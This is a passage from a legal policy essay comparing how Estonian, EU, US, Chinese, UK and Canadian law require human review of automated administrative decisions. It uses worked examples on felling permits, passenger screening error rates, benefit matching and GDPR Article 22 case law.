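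The Supreme Court also wanted every automated decision to carry an electronic seal, which ties a document to the authority that issued it and records the date and time. The ministry answered that the general rules on electronic documents already covered seals. It explained that many decisions now exist first as database entries. A motor-vehicle tax decision, for example, takes effect in that form, and the system adds the seal only when somebody downloads it. The committee's chair, Ando Kiviberg, was concerned that the seal might then show when someone created the document instead of when the authority made the decision. If the law had changed in between, a reader could apply the wrong version. The ministry replied that the decision must state its own date anyway. After Kiviberg had spoken to Pilving, the committee required the seal except where the authority may notify people informally.

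Riigikogu's *Protokoll nr 110* (2026) records the final vote on 17 June as 46 to 7, with two abstentions. Until then, Riigikogu explains, Estonia had automated procedures in several fields but no explicit legal framework setting their limits. The new section also gives applicants and other parties the right to be heard and to have personal contact with someone acting for the authority, and the authority must inform them of these rights. The committee changed an "or" to an "and" to ensure that both groups have these rights.

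### Finding the case that does not fit

Any law that automates typical cases needs a way to identify unusual ones. So does a law that relies on safeguards, if they are to work before the decision. As the felling permits showed, a program treats a case as ordinary when it has no rule for it. The signal to stop must therefore come from outside the rules that decide the case: from a simpler rule that only sorts cases, a person who raises a concern, or random selection.

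The simplest sorting rule is a list of exclusions, which only has to identify cases that may be difficult, not settle how they should be decided. A list that included the green network would have caught all ten Päraküla notices. But a list contains only what its drafters thought of, and the Board did not think of the network. A year later it might miss something else, such as a protected species that nobody had recorded in the county before.

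A list of *inclusions* is safer. The authority names the cases that the system may decide, and all others go to an official, including kinds that nobody foresaw. For felling, the list might contain small sanitary fellings and plots outside the network, away from known habitats. This method takes staff time, because many harmless cases will also be missing from the list. The system can still overlook a problem, since a plot can meet every condition on the list and contain an orchid that isn't in the register.

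Missing-data flags stop a case when a required field is empty. The Päraküla software would have stopped if it had contained a field for the effect on the network, because no register could have filled that field. The flag's usefulness therefore depends on how well somebody has listed the relevant facts from the statute. When the list is thorough, the flag is a strong safeguard, because a missing answer is easy to detect even when the answer itself takes judgment.

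Risk filters like the German tax office's can flag a case that differs from most earlier ones, even if nobody specified the feature in advance. But a case that is rare in the data may be legally simple, such as a taxpayer with an exotic but clear source of income, and a legally unusual case, such as a plot in the green network, may look like thousands of others. The ten notices covered 8.5 hectares in total, less than a hectare each on average, and a filter that examined them one at a time would have found nothing unusual. A filter that grouped notices by place might have flagged ten in the same village in the same month, but somebody would have had to decide that clusters matter, which again requires a view of what the law protects.

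A free-text field relies on the applicant to report unusual facts. It works well in tax and benefit cases, where the person who knows about the hospital stay also gains by mentioning it. Reading thousands of entries used to be expensive, but a language model can now pick out those that might matter and send them to an official. In the felling case, the field would probably have stayed empty, because the forest owner wanted a permit and had no reason to mention endangered birds. The people who claimed to know about the birds were not filling in the form. The German duty in section 24 has the same limit, since it covers what the parties state.

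Hearing people before the decision could fill that gap if the authority hears more than the applicant, as the Estonian Court required through public notice. Of these methods, only a hearing could have corrected the Board's view of the law as well as its facts, because an objector can argue that the network needs protection even where the plan contains no ban. But this depends on somebody noticing the application, and a plot far from any village, with no association nearby, may get no comments in ten days, whatever lives there. An authority also may not have to hold a hearing. Since 1976, German law has allowed authorities to skip one when they issue decisions with the help of automatic equipment, though some scholars now want to revise this exception because technology has made hearings easier.

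Random sampling needs neither a list nor an objector, but it finds rare cases slowly. Suppose that 20 out of 20,000 notices a year have a relevant feature that the program misses, and that officials examine a random 2 percent, or 400 notices. Each of the 20 has a 98 percent chance of escaping, so the chance that the officials see at least one is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. To raise it to 95 percent, they would have to examine roughly 14 percent of all notices, or 2,800. Even then they would, on average, see only about three of the 20, and the other 17 owners would get their permits. Sampling is therefore more useful for discovering that a rule is faulty than for rescuing individual cases.

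A sample is much more likely to include a frequent fault than a rare one. If 1,000 of the 20,000 notices concerned core areas of the network, a 2 percent sample would include about 20 of them. But the official who examined those 20 would probably have shared the Board's reading of the law and passed them all without recognising the fault. An examiner from outside the authority, such as an ecologist or a lawyer from the audit office, would have been more likely to recognise it.

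The Estonian drafts relied heavily on a right to contact an official. The Supreme Court objected that such a right offers a response to errors but does not prevent them. This may be tolerable for a benefit or a tax bill, since the woman who was in hospital can telephone, explain and get her interest back, provided that she understands from the decision why the office charged it. The right is of little use when an automated decision gives applicants what they wanted but harms something else. The owners at Päraküla had no reason to call the Board. The association did have a reason, but it was not the applicant, nobody had told it about the notices, and in 2021 an owner could start felling as soon as the software had registered them.

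## Human checks required because automated matches are often wrong

Some laws require an official because the software is often wrong about the facts, which is a simpler reason than the need for discretion. These laws are the closest comparison to the Estonian Supreme Court's reasoning, under which a human is also needed where the technology is not good enough. They apply to systems that search for matches, such as a passenger on a police list, a benefit claimant with undeclared income or a driver caught on camera running a red light.

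The EU's check on air passengers is the best-documented example. Airlines keep a passenger name record (PNR) for each booking, which includes names, itinerary, contact and payment details, and baggage information. Under the PNR Directive of 2016, they start sending these records 48 to 24 hours before departure to a passenger information unit, an office that each member state sets up to fight terrorism and serious crime. The unit's software compares every record with databases of wanted people and objects, and may also apply criteria that officials have set in advance. The European Commission's (2020) review of the directive gives examples of such criteria: a ticket from a travel agency that traffickers use, a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose, or luggage that does not fit the length of the stay.

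When the software reports a hit, an official must examine that passenger's record individually. The unit passes the hit to the police or another competent authority only if the official confirms it. Many innocent people fit the criteria. A family may take a long and expensive route to see a grandmother on the way, and a passenger may have the same name as a wanted man.

### Why a low error rate can make most hits wrong

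Suppose one million people travel and 100 of them are real targets. The software detects 90 percent of the targets and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else. It therefore produces 90 correct hits and, from the other 999,900 travellers, about 1,000 false ones. The share of hits that are right is

90 ÷ (90 + 1,000) ≈ 0.083

or about 8 percent. An innocent traveller has only one chance in a thousand of being flagged, but there are almost 10,000 innocent travellers for every target, so the false hits far outnumber the correct ones.

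| What changes | Correct hits | False hits | Share of hits that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| The software detects every target | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| The false-alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| The false-alarm rate falls to 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| There are 10,000 targets instead of 100 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

The share of matches that are wrong depends mainly on the false-alarm rate and how rare the targets are, and the authority controls only the false-alarm rate. Better detection of the targets barely reduces that share.

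An authority buying such a system should ask what share of its hits will be right among the people it will actually screen, because overall accuracy can mislead. The original system is wrong about only 1,010 people in a million (1,000 false hits and 10 missed targets), so a supplier could truthfully call it 99.9 percent accurate. A program that never flagged anyone would be useless, yet it would be 99.99 percent accurate because it would be wrong only about the 100 targets.

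Errors in a register are spread across all of a benefits office's decisions, whereas a search system's false alarms are all among the files it flags, about one in a thousand.

The small number of hits also makes human review practical. At 15 minutes per hit, officials would need about 270 hours to examine 1,090 hits, compared with 250,000 hours for a million travellers. But they would never see the 10 targets the software missed. The Päraküla permits were also a failure to flag cases. The software registered the notices without raising an alarm, so a duty to review hits would not have stopped any of the permits.

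### The EU court's three rulings

The Court of Justice of the EU (2017) first dealt with these checks in Opinion 1/15, on a draft agreement to send passenger data to Canada. It accepted that Canada could receive data on all passengers, including those not under suspicion, because leaving out certain groups or regions could defeat the purpose of the search. But the software applied preset models to unverified data, so it was bound to make some mistakes. Any positive result therefore needed an "individual re-examination by non-automated means" (quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2017) before the authorities took any measure against a passenger. The court ruled that the EU could not conclude the agreement as drafted, partly because it allowed Canada to keep too much data on passengers who had already left the country.

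In October 2020, in *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court of Justice of the EU applied the same requirement to telephone and internet data. French law let the state require telecoms companies to search their customers' traffic and location data automatically for signs of terrorism. The court held that these searches interfere with fundamental rights whatever happens to the data afterwards, and are likely to deter people from expressing themselves freely. It allowed them only during a serious threat to national security, with review by a court or an independent body. A person must also re-examine each positive result before the authorities act on it, for instance by starting to collect someone's data in real time. People under secret surveillance don't know there is anything to challenge, so the official who re-examines the result may be the only one who can correct a mistake in time.

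The most detailed ruling is *Ligue des droits humains* of 21 June 2022, in which a Belgian human rights association challenged Belgium's law implementing the PNR Directive. The Court of Justice of the EU (2022) upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It noted that individual review had shown the software to be wrong about "at least five out of six individuals identified" in 2018 and 2019.

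The figure of five out of six (83.3 percent) comes from the Commission's percentages, which support it for 2018 but not quite for 2019. In 2018 the software flagged 0.25 percent of passengers and officials confirmed 0.04 percent, so they rejected 84 percent of the hits. In 2019 the software flagged 0.59 percent and officials passed on 0.11 percent, so they rejected about 81 percent, which is less than five out of six even allowing for rounding. "More than four out of five" would be correct for both years. For every million passengers in 2019, the software produced about 5,900 hits, of which officials rejected 4,800 and passed on 1,100.

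These percentages measure how often officials disagreed with the software, which is not quite the same as how often it was wrong. An official may reject a hit that identified the right person if the police have no need to act. Police may also find that a passenger is innocent after an official has confirmed the hit. Nobody knows how many real targets the software missed, so its detection rate is unknown.

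The court accepted that false hits and missed targets limit the system's suitability, but did not consider it unsuitable, because the searches had already identified some dangerous passengers. It added that suitability depends essentially on the human verification working properly. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, objects in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* that an error rate of five in six should have been enough to show that the automated analysis was unsuitable.

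The error rate alone does not prove that. A first filter that reduces a million passengers to 5,900 can be useful even if most of the 5,900 are innocent, as long as the second check is good and nothing happens to them before it is done. But EDRi is right to be suspicious of how much the court expects of the second check. The Commission's evidence of success consists largely of individual cases that member states supplied, such as a smuggler arrested with four kilograms of heroin. Such cases show that the system sometimes works, but not how many of the 1,100 confirmed hits per million led to anything. That number would be needed to judge whether the results justify examining everyone's travel data.

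### What the court requires of the review

The court set standards for the review because so much depends on it. The official may pass on a hit only if there is a reasonable suspicion that the passenger is involved in terrorism or serious crime. A hit doesn't automatically establish that suspicion, because it may be based on weak evidence such as a long route or a shared name. The official also must not pass on a hit if there is reason to believe the processing produced a discriminatory result.

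Each unit must give its staff clear, objective criteria for both questions, so that the outcome does not depend on who does the review. It must also keep records of the reviews so that the data protection officer and the national supervisory authority can check them. The unit, the officer and the authority all need enough staff and equipment. If the software and the reviewing official reach different results, the police must prefer the official's.

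The court also said that a passenger does not have to be told the exact search criteria during the administrative procedure, since that would help criminals avoid them. But the passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and the programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court. The same applies to the criteria for the human review. If the case goes to court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the search criteria, and so must the passenger, unless state security is at risk.

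These requirements also limit which software can be used. The directive refers to "pre-determined" criteria, which the court reads as ruling out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of each one, without human intervention or review. If nobody can find out why a program flagged a passenger, the official cannot check the reason and the passenger cannot challenge it. It is less clear whether a unit may use a model that it trains once, tests and then leaves unchanged. The criteria in such a model stay fixed, so they may count as "pre-determined", but the court's objection to opacity applies almost as strongly.

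By 2020 all member states had written the duty to verify hits into national law, according to the European Commission. Four had not correctly adopted the ban on discriminatory search criteria. In those countries, officials' checks for discrimination had to make up for this weakness in the law.

### ETIAS: automatic approval, manual refusal

The EU plans a similar arrangement, the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), for visitors who need no visa. People from 59 countries will have to obtain an authorisation before a short stay. *European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS)*, by Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), describes a central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, and national units in 30 countries. These units will look for security, illegal immigration and public health risks.

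Under the ETIAS Regulation of 2018, software compares each application with police and migration databases, a watchlist and a set of screening rules. If there is no hit, the system issues the authorisation automatically. If there is a hit, the central unit has 12 hours to check whether the data belong to the applicant. It deletes a false hit, and the system issues the authorisation. If the data do match, or doubt remains, a national unit processes the application by hand.

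The national unit's task then depends on the kind of hit. If the applicant's passport is on record as stolen, or another state has entered an alert to refuse that person entry, the unit must refuse the authorisation once officials are sure they have the right person or passport. Other hits come from screening rules, which combine features such as age range, nationality, city of residence and occupation that are statistically associated with a risk, for example of overstaying. Even a correct hit of this kind shows only that the applicant belongs to the group, so the regulation forbids the unit to decide automatically on it and requires an individual assessment of the risk.

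Nobody has yet seen how this works in practice, because ETIAS is not in operation. The start date given by the IDPC, the last quarter of 2026, is out of date. In July 2026 the Commission said that it would set a date "once all conditions are in place", according to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*. *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (Corry, 2026) reported that there was still no date on 14 October. The delay stems from the Entry/Exit System, a separate EU database that records when travellers cross the border.

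### The American rule on computer matching

American law applies the same idea to benefit payments. In 1988 Congress added rules on computer matching to the Privacy Act because agencies had begun to compare benefit rolls with payrolls, bank records and one another's files. The Act already required agencies to keep reasonably accurate records, and the matching rules in 5 U.S.C. 552a(p) also regulate what an agency may do when it finds a match.

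An agency may not stop, reduce or issue a final denial of a federal benefit because of a match until it has independently verified the information. It must then send the person a notice with its findings and an explanation of how to contest them, and wait for the response period to end. That period is 30 days unless another one applies. An agency may act sooner if waiting could endanger public health or safety.

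Verification means investigating and confirming the specific facts the agency wants to act on. If income or assets are involved, the agency must confirm the amount, whether the person could use the money, and when the person had it. For instance, a match might show that a claimant's name is on an account holding $20,000. The agency would have to find out whether the money belongs to the claimant or to an elderly father whose bills the claimant pays.

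The averaged incomes used in Australia's Robodebt scheme would have failed this test because they did not show when people had earned the money. The department also could not have relied on people's failure to reply. Under the American rule, if a person does not respond to the notice, the agency can proceed only if it has already verified the information itself.

The American rule requires independent verification but does not explicitly require that a human do it. A program could in principle do some of the verification by querying a second source, such as the employer's payroll. An official who reads the same record on another screen has not independently verified it. In this respect, the rule is better suited to correcting factual errors than a simple requirement that a person look at the case, because correcting a wrong entry requires new evidence.

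Congress added an exception to the verification requirement in 1990. Each agency that takes part in matching has a Data Integrity Board of senior officials, which can waive verification if the information is limited to the person's identity and the amount of benefits that the agency supplying the data has itself paid under a federal programme. The board must also find that there is a high degree of confidence that the information is accurate. For example, the Social Security Administration should know whether it paid someone $900 last month. The exception does not cover bank balances or estimates of earnings, which would not justify the same confidence.

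Under the exception, whether an agency must verify data depends on how accurate that type of data is. But the agency must still send the notice and wait. Congress evidently thought that reliable data could replace the investigation, but not the person's chance to object. A correct payment record can belong to somebody else with a similar number, and the person who receives the notice will see the mistake at once.

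The rule does not cover all matches. The Act's definition, as published by the US Department of Justice, excludes many matches that use tax information, including those for tax administration and some for intercepting tax refunds, as well as certain matches in criminal investigations of a named person. Some of these programmes have their own safeguards, but others give the person less protection when the state takes money. The board is also made up of the agency's own officials, so an agency that wants to save money on verification helps to judge whether its data are good enough.

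### Camera evidence in China

In November 2018 a camera in the Chinese city of Ningbo identified Dong Mingzhu, the head of the appliance maker Gree, as a jaywalker, and a public screen displayed the supposed offence. The camera had photographed an advertisement with Dong's face on the side of a passing bus. Anyone looking at the picture would have seen the mistake. The police deleted the record.

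China's legislature revised its general law on fines and other administrative penalties in January 2021. Article 41 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) regulates electronic monitoring. Authorities must place the equipment reasonably, mark it clearly and make its locations public. Its recordings of violations must be authentic, clear, complete and accurate, and authorities must review them against that standard. Authorities may not use a recording as evidence for a penalty if nobody has reviewed it or it fails the review.

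This standard resembles the Estonian requirement of accurate and complete data, but it applies to one piece of evidence. A photograph can be accurate but incomplete. If a driver crosses a red light to let an ambulance through, a picture that shows only the front of the car leaves out the most important fact, the ambulance. A reviewer who watches a few more seconds of video will see it.

Article 41 also sets a clearer consequence for skipping the review than the European rules do. An unreviewed recording cannot count as evidence, so an authority with no other evidence cannot impose the penalty. That makes the review hard to skip, at least when drivers challenge their fines. The article says the authority must review the recording, but does not say outright that a person must watch it. Lawmakers probably had a person in mind, though, because article 42 requires qualified enforcement officers,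 normally at least two, to impose penalties. The authority must also inform the driver promptly and make it easy for them to see the evidence and respond, which again brings in someone who knows what happened at the junction.

### Should the check end once the software is accurate enough?

If officials must check automated matches because so many are wrong, the case for checking weakens as errors become rarer. The American exception already reflects this reasoning for one type of data, and the Estonian Court's wording suggests the same reasoning.

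One reason to drop the check is that officials also make mistakes. Suppose an official rejects 80 percent of false hits but also 3 percent of correct ones. In the example with 1,000 false and 90 correct hits, the official removes 800 false hits and loses about three correct ones, so errors fall from 1,000 to about 203. If a better system produces 1,000 hits, of which 990 are correct, the same official removes eight of the ten false hits but loses about 30 correct ones, so errors rise from 10 to about 32. With these invented rates, review reduces total errors only if more than about 3.6 percent of hits are wrong.

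That calculation treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but they rarely are. If stopping an innocent traveller is ten times as bad as letting a correct hit go, review is worthwhile once about 0.4 percent of hits are wrong. For a bomb threat, letting a correct hit go might be the worse error. We need evidence to know whether real reviewers do as well as this imaginary one, but the threshold can't be set by looking at the software alone.

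Human review also intrudes on the privacy of falsely matched passengers, because an official reads their travel details although they have done nothing wrong. The Commission considers a false hit a greater interference with a passenger's rights than merely storing the data. More accurate software would reduce that intrusion by producing fewer false hits. Dropping the review would spare the passengers who were still falsely matched an official's scrutiny, but the police could then meet them at the gate, which would be worse for them.

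One reason to keep the human check is that officials' reviews are the only way to know the error rate, including that more than four in five hits were wrong. Lists go out of date and travel habits change, so a system that was accurate when the authority tested it may not stay accurate. An authority could address much of this concern by reviewing a random sample of hits and returning to full review if the results got worse.

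Checking a sample does little for people whom the software misidentifies every time. Someone who shares a name and date of birth with a wanted person may produce a hit on every flight, even if the false-alarm rate for all passengers is close to zero. An individual review can clear that person each time, and the American notice would at least allow them to object. But passengers whom the police search at the airport usually get no warning beforehand.

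The best reason for keeping the human check is that a correct match often doesn't settle the legal question. In a speech, Biltgen (2024), a judge at the Court of Justice, refers to *Commission v Spain*. Spain had turned away two Algerian men married to EU citizens solely because a shared European police database listed them as people to be refused entry. The court held in 2006 that Spain had broken EU law because it should first have checked whether each man posed a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat, as the law on EU citizens' families required. The men really were in the database, so a more accurate search would not have answered that question.

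The PNR Directive forbids authorities to take a decision that seriously affects a passenger based only on an automated result, and it makes no exception for accurate software. A member state therefore could not drop human review by proving that its automated matches were nearly always right. The EU would have to amend the directive first, and even then the courts might still require human review as a matter of fundamental rights.

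A sensible rule would therefore depend on what a match proves. If the match itself settles the case, as with the amount of a pension that an agency has paid, reliable data plus a notice and occasional sampling can replace individual review. If the match only gives a reason to look more closely, an official still has to examine the case, however accurate the software becomes. A felling notice can raise both kinds of question. A map match settles whether the plot lies in the green network, but not whether felling there would cut the network in two.

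## Human decisions required by the stakes or at a person's request

The Estonian Supreme Court requires a human when the software cannot decide lawfully, and the rules on automated matches require one because so many matches are wrong. Other laws can require a human even if the system works perfectly, either because the decision seriously affects someone or because that person asks for one. The GDPR uses both criteria, British law now relies mostly on the person's request, and Canada's federal government relies on how serious the effect is.

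### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the article applies only if three conditions are all met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect.

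The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court reads the word broadly, partly because under recital 71 in the preamble a decision "may include a measure". An administrative decision in an individual case plainly qualifies.

Automated processing includes profiling, which means using a computer to evaluate personal aspects such as someone's health, finances or behaviour. The word "including" suggests that a decision can also qualify without profiling, for example when a program calculates a benefit from income and the number of children. Recital 71 slightly favours the opposite reading, because it describes decisions "evaluating personal aspects". The SCHUFA case concerned a score, which is clearly profiling, so the Court did not have to decide whether profiling is required.

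The effect required by Article 22 excludes many trivial decisions by private firms but very few decisions by authorities, because an administrative decision nearly always has a legal effect. The wording does not distinguish large effects from small ones, or good from bad. Refusing to waive €5 of interest has a legal effect, and so does granting child benefit. Almost any automated administrative decision about a person therefore meets this requirement, even when little is at stake.

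Although the article is worded as a right, the Court held that it contains a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has given explicit consent, or EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. An authority will normally need the third, because few administrative decisions involve a contract and consent is hardly free if the alternative is to wait months for a benefit. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data in a disability benefit claim, are harder to automate than decisions on parking permits, because the person must have consented explicitly or the law must serve a substantial public interest.

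For decisions based on a contract or consent, the article gives people at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, it mentions only "suitable measures", but the Court held that the authorising law must provide at least the same three rights. Relying on recital 71, the Court added that the law must require appropriate statistical methods, measures to correct inaccurate data and reduce errors, data security, and protection against discrimination. National law also may not override the GDPR's general principles, including accuracy. A statute providing only that an office "may decide automatically" would therefore not be enough.

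The legislature thus largely determines when an official must take part. An official must take part in every case unless a law authorises the automation or one of the other two exceptions applies. If a law authorises it, the GDPR guarantees an official's involvement only to people who ask for it. The Court's rulings concern the original wording of article 22, which the European Commission proposed to revise in November 2025.

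### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a loan to a woman, named in the judgment as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

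If SCHUFA had been right that only the bank made a decision, nobody would have had to explain the refusal properly, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court closed this gap by holding that calculating the score is itself a decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led the bank to refuse a loan. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score counted as a decision because of this finding. The same score might not count as one at a bank whose staff often disregarded it.

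The SCHUFA ruling concerned private firms, but its reasoning also affects partly automated decisions by authorities. The Austrian employment service, for example, planned to leave the final decision on jobseekers to its counsellors. That does not by itself keep its sorting software outside article 22, because the software's grouping could count as the decision if counsellors followed it almost every time.

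An authority could find out by recording how often its officials depart from the system's output. However, the Court set no percentage, and the figure is hard to interpret. An official who studies every file and agrees with a good system 98 percent of the time has the same agreement rate as one who approves 98 percent of its suggestions unread. A court would also need to know how the officials reached their conclusions.

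The ruling also helps people affected by chain decisions, in which one body's calculation largely determines another body's decision. They can demand an explanation from the body that made the calculation, which is usually the only one that can give it.

### An explanation that lets someone object

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided how good such an explanation must be. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet later sent her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Viennese court that referred the case, this information suggested very good credit, which did not fit the assessment the operator had relied on.

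The Court held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, because someone who does not know why they were refused cannot effectively contest the refusal. The explanation must let them understand which of their data the system used. A complex formula does not satisfy this right, nor does a description of every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. In a case like CK's, it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

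The right to an explanation is in article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, but the Court based the right to verify that the data are accurate on the opening words of article 15(1), which give people access to the data themselves. People may need both the explanation and the data. If the woman wrongly refused a housing supplement had an employer who mistyped her earnings, she would probably spot the wrong figure in a copy of her data. But if nobody had programmed the system to deduct maintenance, every figure in the copy would be correct, and she would need an explanation of how the office had calculated her income. She would also have to know, or find out, that the law allows the deduction.

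The method of explanation the Court suggested might not help her. The office could truthfully tell her that she would have received the supplement with an income below €1,200. She would learn how far she was from the limit, but not that the office had used the wrong formula to calculate the difference.

A company also cannot refuse to give an explanation merely by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access where it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A government authority that buys its software would presumably face the same limit.

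An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but the authority responsible for enforcing that decision thought the company had done enough, and the Court of Justice did not rule until February 2025. Few people would pursue a case over a €10 phone contract for more than five years, so many bad explanations will go unchallenged if the right depends on individuals persisting.

### The United Kingdom: permission with safeguards

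After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR, including article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The new rules do not apply retroactively (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, 2026). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, 2026).

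Article 22A keeps the test of a legal or similarly significant effect. A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data. They are allowed only if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data involved, or if there is a substantial public interest and a contract or law makes the decision necessary or permits it. The article also bans solely automated significant decisions that rely on a new legal basis called "recognised legitimate interest". This ban matters mainly to private firms.

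Outside those restrictions, authorities may automate significant decisions if they provide the safeguards in article 22C. They must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old article required a law authorising the automated decision, unless there was a contract or consent. An authority still needs a legal power to make the decision, but data protection law now requires a law authorising its automation only if sensitive data are involved. Parliament might therefore never discuss whether a particular benefit is suitable for automation, whereas the Estonian and German legislatures sometimes must.

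Article 22D lets the government change the scope of these rules by regulation, with parliament's approval. A minister can add safeguards and may not amend article 22C, but can declare that certain procedures do or do not involve a human meaningfully. Declaring that a procedure does involve a human meaningfully would remove the safeguards from it without amending article 22C.

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026) explains that, under data protection law, human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and is also something an organisation may have to provide. These two roles can conflict. If an official is meaningfully involved before the decision, the claimant loses the right under article 22C to demand human intervention afterwards. That is reasonable if the official really examined the case, but it gives an office a reason to add a quick check and call it meaningful. The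 ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which opened for consultation on 31 March 2026, addresses what counts as meaningful involvement.

The Act's separate regime for the police and other law enforcement bodies covers only decisions with adverse effects. These bodies may withhold the safeguards where necessary, for instance to avoid damaging an investigation. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This makes sense because a suspect who does not know about a decision cannot ask anyone to reconsider it. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gave no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore fall outside that definition if an official could have intervened, even if the official never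 looked at it.

### Canada: four impact levels

The requirements in Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making apply without anyone having to request them. The directive covers federal systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, and assigns each system one of four impact levels. In the 2023 version published by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, a Level I decision has little or no impact, and its effects are usually reversible and brief. A Level IV decision has very high impact, often with irreversible and perpetual effects. The affected interests include people's rights, dignity, health and finances, and the ongoing sustainability of an ecosystem.

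At Levels I and II, a system may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a human must intervene at specific points in the procedure and make the final decision. The department's deputy head must approve a Level III system before it goes into use, and the Treasury Board must approve a Level IV system.

Departments determine the level with a questionnaire, which the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes. Its 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points:

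| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover measures such as consultation, data quality checks and ways to appeal. If a department earns at least 80 percent of those points, it deducts 15 percent from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level: up to 25 percent is Level I, up to 50 percent Level II, up to 75 percent Level III, and anything higher Level IV.

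Suppose a system scores 90 of 169 risk points, or about 53 percent. This puts it in Level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the department qualifies for the deduction, the score falls to 76.5 points, or about 45 percent, and the system moves to Level II. Good safeguards can therefore remove the requirement for a human decision. They may well make errors rarer, but they do not make an error less serious for the person it affects.

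The level also depends on much more than the stakes. A system with the maximum score for both impact and decision would have 60 points from those areas, or about 36 percent. Those points alone would put it in Level II, however much harm it could do. To reach Level III, it would need about 27 more points from the other areas, which a simple program that uses no personal data may not get.

A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is a serious weakness, because a department that has never investigated a possible harm can receive a lower level than one that has investigated and found it.

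The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a proposal for the June 2025 amendment, kept the requirement that a human make the final decision at the two highest levels. It added that people must review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness at those levels, and that they can override the system's decisions at the lower levels. The government's list of main changes in the final amendment covers transparency, senior officials' accountability, testing and monitoring. The guidance on the questionnaire, dated 28 May 2026, still ties the extent of human involvement to the level. In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues described the human final decision as a current requirement, although they cited the 2023 version. The rule has therefore almost certainly survived, though its exact wording may have changed.

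According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers about 97 federal institutions but not the Canada Revenue Agency. It also excludes systems that only apply straightforward criteria from a statute, such as a system that checks whether an applicant is at least 18. It does cover rule-based systems that replace or assist human judgment.

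### The same three cases under each rule

The table compares the rules on the same cases, where their differences are clearest. "Authorised" means that a law permits the automated decision and provides the safeguards the GDPR requires. None of the decisions uses sensitive data.

| Case | Estonian Supreme Court | GDPR | United Kingdom | Canada |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A company's felling permit that affects neighbours and uses no personal data | Human required if the system cannot assess the effects lawfully | No human required | No human required | Human required only at Levels III and IV |
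| A wrong benefit refusal whose recipient never complains | Human required if the system cannot decide lawfully, but the office may not notice | Human required unless authorised | No human required | Human required only at Levels III and IV |
| A high-stakes decision that the system gets right | No human required | On request if authorised, otherwise always | On request | Human required at Levels III and IV, if the directive covers the system |

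In the felling case, the system uses maps and forest data, and the neighbours lose the trees that sheltered their land from wind and noise. The GDPR does not protect them, because the system processed no data about them. The British safeguards likewise apply only to a decision about a data subject that is based at least partly on personal data. The result could change if the landowner were a private person, since the notice would then contain personal data. In the EU, without an authorising law, article 22 could then require an official to decide on that owner's permit, and the neighbours might benefit by accident. Whether anyone considers the neighbours' interests should not depend on whether a person or a company owns the forest.

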